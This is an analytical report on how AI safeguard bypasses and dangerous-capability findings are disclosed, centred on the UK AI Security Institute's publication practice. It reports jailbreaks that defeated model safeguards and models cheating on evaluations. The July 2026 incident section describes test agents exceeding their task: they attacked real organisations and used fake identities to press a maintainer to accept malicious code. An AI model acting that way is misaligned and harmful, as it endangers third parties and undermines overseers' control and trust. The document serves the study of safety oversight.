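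Defenders need to know what attackers' models can do, and they can often act on that knowledge without seeing the details. In the British government case study *When AI Leaves the Lab*, officials cite the UK AI Security Institute's evaluations of recent models to explain why they are exploring frontier AI for the government's own cyber defence. They didn't need to see a working attack to learn from those evaluations that the threat had grown.

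The other reply is that many problems in AI products are ordinary software flaws, such as a server that exposes private data, and the usual disclosure practices suit these well. The AI industry has been slow to adopt those practices. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting a flaw and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-specific risks.

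The software practice of first warning whoever can reduce the danger therefore also suits AI. For a capability finding, that may mean telling software makers or health agencies as well as the developer. Publishing full details after a fixed period works badly for AI, because it depends on a fix that may never be made. A tester can still publish that a capability exists while withholding the steps that would help someone use it.

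### "From bugs to bypasses"

In the UK AI Security Institute's September 2025 post *From bugs to bypasses*, the NCSC's Kate S and the institute's Robert Kirk examined how far vulnerability disclosure could help with weaknesses in an AI model's safeguards. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, they started from the NCSC's existing toolkit for software flaws and considered two kinds of programme, one that pays people who report a bypass and one that only receives reports. They also drew on the institute's experience of judging a public red-teaming competition.

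Much of the process used for software carries over to AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports Kate S and Kirk's advice that a developer should first review its own safeguards and address known weaknesses. It should also tell participants exactly what counts as success, and make each report easy to track and reproduce, for instance with a unique identifier. Kate S and Kirk hoped that such programmes would keep safeguards effective after a model's release and encourage responsible disclosure. But sorting the reports could take a lot of work, and a company without mature security practices might mishandle them.

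Kate S and Kirk left open the questions on which AI differs most from ordinary software. A tester may not know where a model will be used, which makes it hard to judge how serious a bypass is. The same bypass may work on several companies' models, so telling only one company leaves the others exposed. Kate S and Kirk also asked how developers should fix the weaknesses people find, and how public the programmes should be.

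By August 2026, companies differed in how they handled reports of safeguard bypasses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how OpenAI and Anthropic both paid for reports of bypasses related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but required participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covered even weaknesses it had already fixed. For cyber-related bypasses of its Fable 5 model, Anthropic let anyone report without an agreement, publish at a time coordinated with the company, and alert other affected developers. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded safeguard bypasses from their disclosure programmes. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he sent SpaceXAI evidence of a bypass that produced guidance on a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply.

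Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute Anthropic's openness on cyber to outside pressure after the government forced Fable off the market, rather than to a difference in how severe the risks are. Evidence of a biological bypass may itself contain dangerous instructions, which is a safety reason to treat biology and cyber differently. But this does not justify permanent silence about the existence of a weakness that the company has fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that agreements keep the prompts and harmful outputs secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. The agreements would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers immediately.

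### NIST's draft advice on what to publish

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) contains more detailed advice on publication. It is the second draft of voluntary guidelines known as NIST AI 800-1, following a first draft in 2024. According to the Federal Register notice, the revision added an appendix on chemical and biological misuse and another on cyber misuse.

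The draft advises developers to publish regular reports on the methods and results of their tests, in as much detail as they can "without introducing risks to public safety". They should also describe their safeguards, but not in so much detail that they stop working. The draft also recommends publishing a policy on how outsiders should report a model's flaws, and promising not to sue or ban researchers who follow it in good faith.

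The appendix on chemical and biological risks is more specific, with examples of what a developer might publish after assessing a risk and what it might share only with a limited group.

| Subject | May be useful to publish | May need a limited audience |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenarios | The general framework for building them | The detailed scenarios |
| Level of risk | The general approach to estimating it | Estimates for specific scenarios |
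| Attackers and their methods | Broad categories of attacker | Specific pathogens, new routes to harm, and steps such as synthesis and delivery |

For the volunteers' test, the draft would let the developer publish the number of participants, how it selected them, the experts' backgrounds and probably the scores of three and twelve. The developer would withhold the pathogen's name and the plans themselves, and would share only with a limited audience any estimate of how likely a particular kind of group would be to succeed with the model's help. The draft warns that several harmless-looking details may become dangerous in combination, so checking each fact separately is not enough. It suggests that developers decide case by case and consult the government about sensitive findings.

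This is more useful for a biological finding than anything in CISA's posts, because it separates evidence about a capability from instructions for using it. But a developer that wanted to hide an embarrassing score could easily cite public safety, and the draft gives nobody the power to check that claim. NIST released the draft on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order behind it, but still took comments until 15 March (NIST, 2025).

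### AI-found flaws in 2026

AI models can now find software flaws, which could strain coordinated disclosure even in computer security. The NCSC has issued guidance warning network defenders that frontier models help both defenders and attackers find weaknesses, according to Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*. If models find flaws faster than people can write and test repairs, reports of unrepaired flaws will pile up.

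A 90-day deadline works when a company can fix a flaw but needs pressure to do it. It works less well for a volunteer maintainer with a long queue of reports, since publishing on schedule would give attackers details of unfixed flaws. Kevin Curran, a cybersecurity professor at Ulster University whom Rowe quotes, warned in 2025 that generative AI was already helping attackers quickly turn published demonstrations of flaws into working attacks. Keeping flaws secret for longer is also risky, because open-weight models have been matching the cyber capabilities of closed ones within months, and attackers can use them to find the same flaws. Maintainers need tested patches along with the reports, and people to review them.

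## What the UK AI Security Institute publishes and what it holds back

Britain's AI Security Institute regularly publishes evidence of dangerous capabilities but withholds details that would help someone use them. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests the leading developers' models, sometimes before release. The government launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it on 14 February 2025. It has no power to demand models or block them. Developers give it access under voluntary agreements, as Shepparton News noted in August 2026.

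*AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024) set out the institute's publication policy. The institute would keep the details of its methods confidential, because anyone who knew them might manipulate the tests. It aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security information. A score may reveal how good an unreleased product is, even though it reveals none of the test questions.

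In October 2024 the institute described its internal precautions in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Staff work in groups with named members and see only what they need to know. Each main AI company and each round of pre-release testing has a code name. These measures protect the companies' secrets, but the testers also hold information on how to draw out harmful abilities and remove safeguards. Their work may produce a more dangerous system than the one they received.

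The institute also had to decide how much to tell the developers. They needed enough information to trust the results and fix problems, but the institute did not want to reveal its full methods. It admitted that it was still "developing our understanding" of how to disclose findings that might relate to national security, although it had already run several pre-release tests. For example, if secret intelligence about a terrorist group led the testers to ask a question that the model answered, a full report to the developer might expose the intelligence, but a vague one might leave the developer unable to fix the model.

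### Five models known only by colours

The institute published its first detailed results in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (May 2024). It had tested five language models already in public use and called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow.

Specialists wrote more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology, some phrased as a novice might ask them. People with doctorates or relevant work experience answered questions from the same set for comparison, with web access and up to an hour per question. Most of the models did about as well as these experts. Green was slightly weaker, and Yellow gave incomplete answers more often. Purple beat the experts at proposing ideas in advanced biology.

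In each hacking challenge, a model had to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. The institute used 83 public challenges for high-school students, 12 public ones for university students and 10 private ones that experts had written for it. The best models solved more than half of the school challenges but made little progress on the university ones. These models did about equally well on the private set, so their scores on the public challenges probably did not come from answers memorized from training data.

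The institute also tried simple attacks on the safeguards of four of the models. All four complied with almost every harmful question within five attempts.

A health official could learn from this that several public models had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology and that their safeguards gave little protection. A hospital choosing between two products could not find out which one was Green, the model that complied with up to 28% of the institute's private harmful questions when no one tried to bypass its safeguards. Other scientists could not repeat the biology test. To identify the models, they could have used Inspect, the institute's free testing software, to run the 95 public hacking challenges on likely candidates and compare scores, but small differences in set-up would have made any match uncertain. In October the institute referred to results from four models, apparently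 from the same exercise, but outsiders had no list of names to check this against.

Only the developers received detailed findings, each for its own model. In the hypothetical biological test described earlier, the company would have learned how its model helped volunteers produce twelve workable plans, while everyone else would have learned only that "Purple" had raised the number from three to twelve.

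### Aggregated results in the Frontier AI Trends Report

In December 2025 the institute summarized two years of research on more than 30 systems in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report mainly gave trends or averages across models rather than each named model's score on each task. The institute said it meant to illustrate trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers". It withheld the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

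The report still contains striking findings. The best models completed half of apprentice-level cyber tasks on average, up from just over a tenth in early 2024. In biology, non-experts' odds of writing a feasible protocol for viral recovery (producing live virus in a laboratory) were 4.7 times as high with frontier models as with only the internet.

The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so the benefit was clear but its size was uncertain. The 4.7 figure compares odds rather than probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have. A feasible protocol is also only a written plan, which a novice might fail to carry out.

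A health agency may not need to know which models the volunteers used, because it has to prepare for better-informed attackers whichever company's model they use.

Aggregation leaves out more of what matters when the results concern safeguards. The institute's experts tested two leading systems released six months apart, and took 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across many biological requests on one and more than seven hours on the other. Simple, widely known jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. The institute attributed such differences mostly to how much effort companies had put into their defences. The aggregated results do not show readers which companies had done little, although the institute knew.

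### Named models and the cyber tests of 2026

The institute had published results for named models as well as anonymous ones. In joint reports with the American institute, it named Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and o1 on 18 December. In November 2025, weeks before the Trends Report, it published tests of three named Claude models for misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend.

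The institute also named the models in its main cyber results of 2026. In April it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a small company network. Soon afterwards it published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to solve one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations from start to finish.

On 1 December the institute announced the results of a much harder test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no route planted for the models to find. The models had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems without human help. The institute took five months to design, build and secure the network, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’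 the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

| OpenAI model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

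Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that it had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". The institute said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models met the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

Several conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary users could not expect the same results. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the machines had automatic protection but that no person or AI system was responding to intrusions. The testers had turned off one group of Windows security features for technical reasons, and a mistake in the network's configuration gave the models better initial access than the institute had intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use. However, the models might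 have been more effective with a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide.

The institute disclosed these conditions itself, so security teams can judge how far the result applies to their own networks. The NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, but the warning came after OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Constantin, the institute tested the model between 10 and 13 November, before its release, but published the results about two weeks after the launch.

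The institute's 2024 policy contains no rule on when to name a model. In the December post, the institute said it was sharing the results, "their implications and what they mean for measuring AI cyber capabilities", which is a reason to publish but does not explain why it named the models. One likely reason is that leaving out the names would have protected little, because OpenAI had already publicly rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" and readers would soon have guessed which model had beaten the test.

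### Biology results for named models

The institute appears to have been more reserved about biology. Several of the posts it lists for 2026 are devoted to a named closed model's cyber capabilities, but none is devoted to such a model's ability to help with biological weapons. The closest is the October study of whether coding agents could re-create published biological AI tools, which concerned engineering skill rather than knowledge of pathogens. It is unclear from the list whether the institute ran other biological tests and kept the results private.

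The institute's general policy on sensitive information would justify treating biology and cyber findings differently, because defenders can patch software far faster than they can prepare for a pathogen. Naming the model that gives the best advice about viruses might also help a malicious user decide which model to use. This is an inference from the policy, since the institute's 2024 statement does not set separate rules for biology and cyber.

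### The July 2026 testing incident

In 2026 the institute had to decide what to publish about a failure of its own. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system. AI agents that were supposed to be solving a simulated hacking challenge had begun acting against real people and organisations on the internet. Staff stopped every run within about an hour. The institute published its *Incident Report* (2026) along with a longer technical report; Cyber Daily gives the date as 4 August.

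The institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs with seven models. It named the models that took them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

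The institute also published how many times it ran each of those two models, which makes the counts easier to interpret. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. These figures are not reliable estimates of how often either model would misbehave, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

Before publishing, the institute told GitHub, the code-hosting service the agents had used. The two organisations removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users the agents had contacted. This resembles coordinated disclosure, because the affected parties heard first and the public soon after. The institute also said it planned to have METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review.

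The institute acknowledged its own part. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, and it had no monitoring designed to work in real time. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to treat going beyond the task as the only way to succeed. The 35-page technical report lists five possible contributing factors, according to Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' legal news service.

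Outside reactions were less sympathetic. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies" (Willison, 2026). Out-Law reports that some commentators wondered whether such incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. That seems unlikely in this case, since the institute publicized its own mistakes and a maintainer's defeat of the agent. In October the institute published two more posts, one on the security changes it had made and one on why Mythos 5 behaved as it did.

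### Accountability, test integrity and voluntary access

Anonymous results make it difficult to hold companies to account. In May 2024 the institute identified models only by colour, which concealed which developer's model had answered harmful questions without any attack. The Trends Report left out the names of companies with weak safeguards. Customers therefore could not tell which products to avoid, and journalists could not tell which companies to question. When the institute also keeps its test questions secret, outsiders have to trust its scores.

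The institute says it keeps its methods secret because publishing them would let people manipulate the tests. Its later work supports this. In April 2026 it reported that an AI agent inside a restricted test environment had identified the organisation running it by name. In July it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Models that already look for shortcuts could cheat even more if the answers were published. But this is only a reason to hide the tasks, since the institute could have said in 2024 which model Green was without revealing any questions.

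Preventing misuse is a better reason to withhold a model's name. The institute gives this reason for withholding details of high-risk tasks. Its stated reasoning could be extended to names, because anyone who knew which public model had the weakest biological safeguards would know which one to misuse. This was a serious risk in May 2024, when the institute's attacks worked on every model it tried them on. The risk largely disappears once the developer of a closed model has fixed the weakness or withdrawn the model, and the institute could then publish the name.

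Another possible reason for anonymity is that companies give the institute access voluntarily, though the institute does not give this reason in its 2024 policy. An embarrassed company could refuse to share its next model, and the testers would lose their chance to find problems before release. The testers also need more than ordinary access. In October 2024 the institute asked for versions of models that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch off safeguards, and regular talks with the developers' technical staff.

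The events of 2026 weaken this argument. The institute named GPT-5.6 Sol in its August incident report, and in September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Despite these two unflattering publications, OpenAI gave the institute a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Other companies might react differently, and OpenAI may welcome official evidence that its models are powerful.

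Some checking is possible without publishing the tests. In May 2024 the institute said it was building an external panel to review future publications. Reviewers with confidential access could look for badly written questions and scoring errors, although a panel chosen by the institute is less independent than a scientist who can repeat the test without permission. The institute also writes down its methods and the general form of its conclusions before testing begins, which makes it harder to change the analysis to suit the results.
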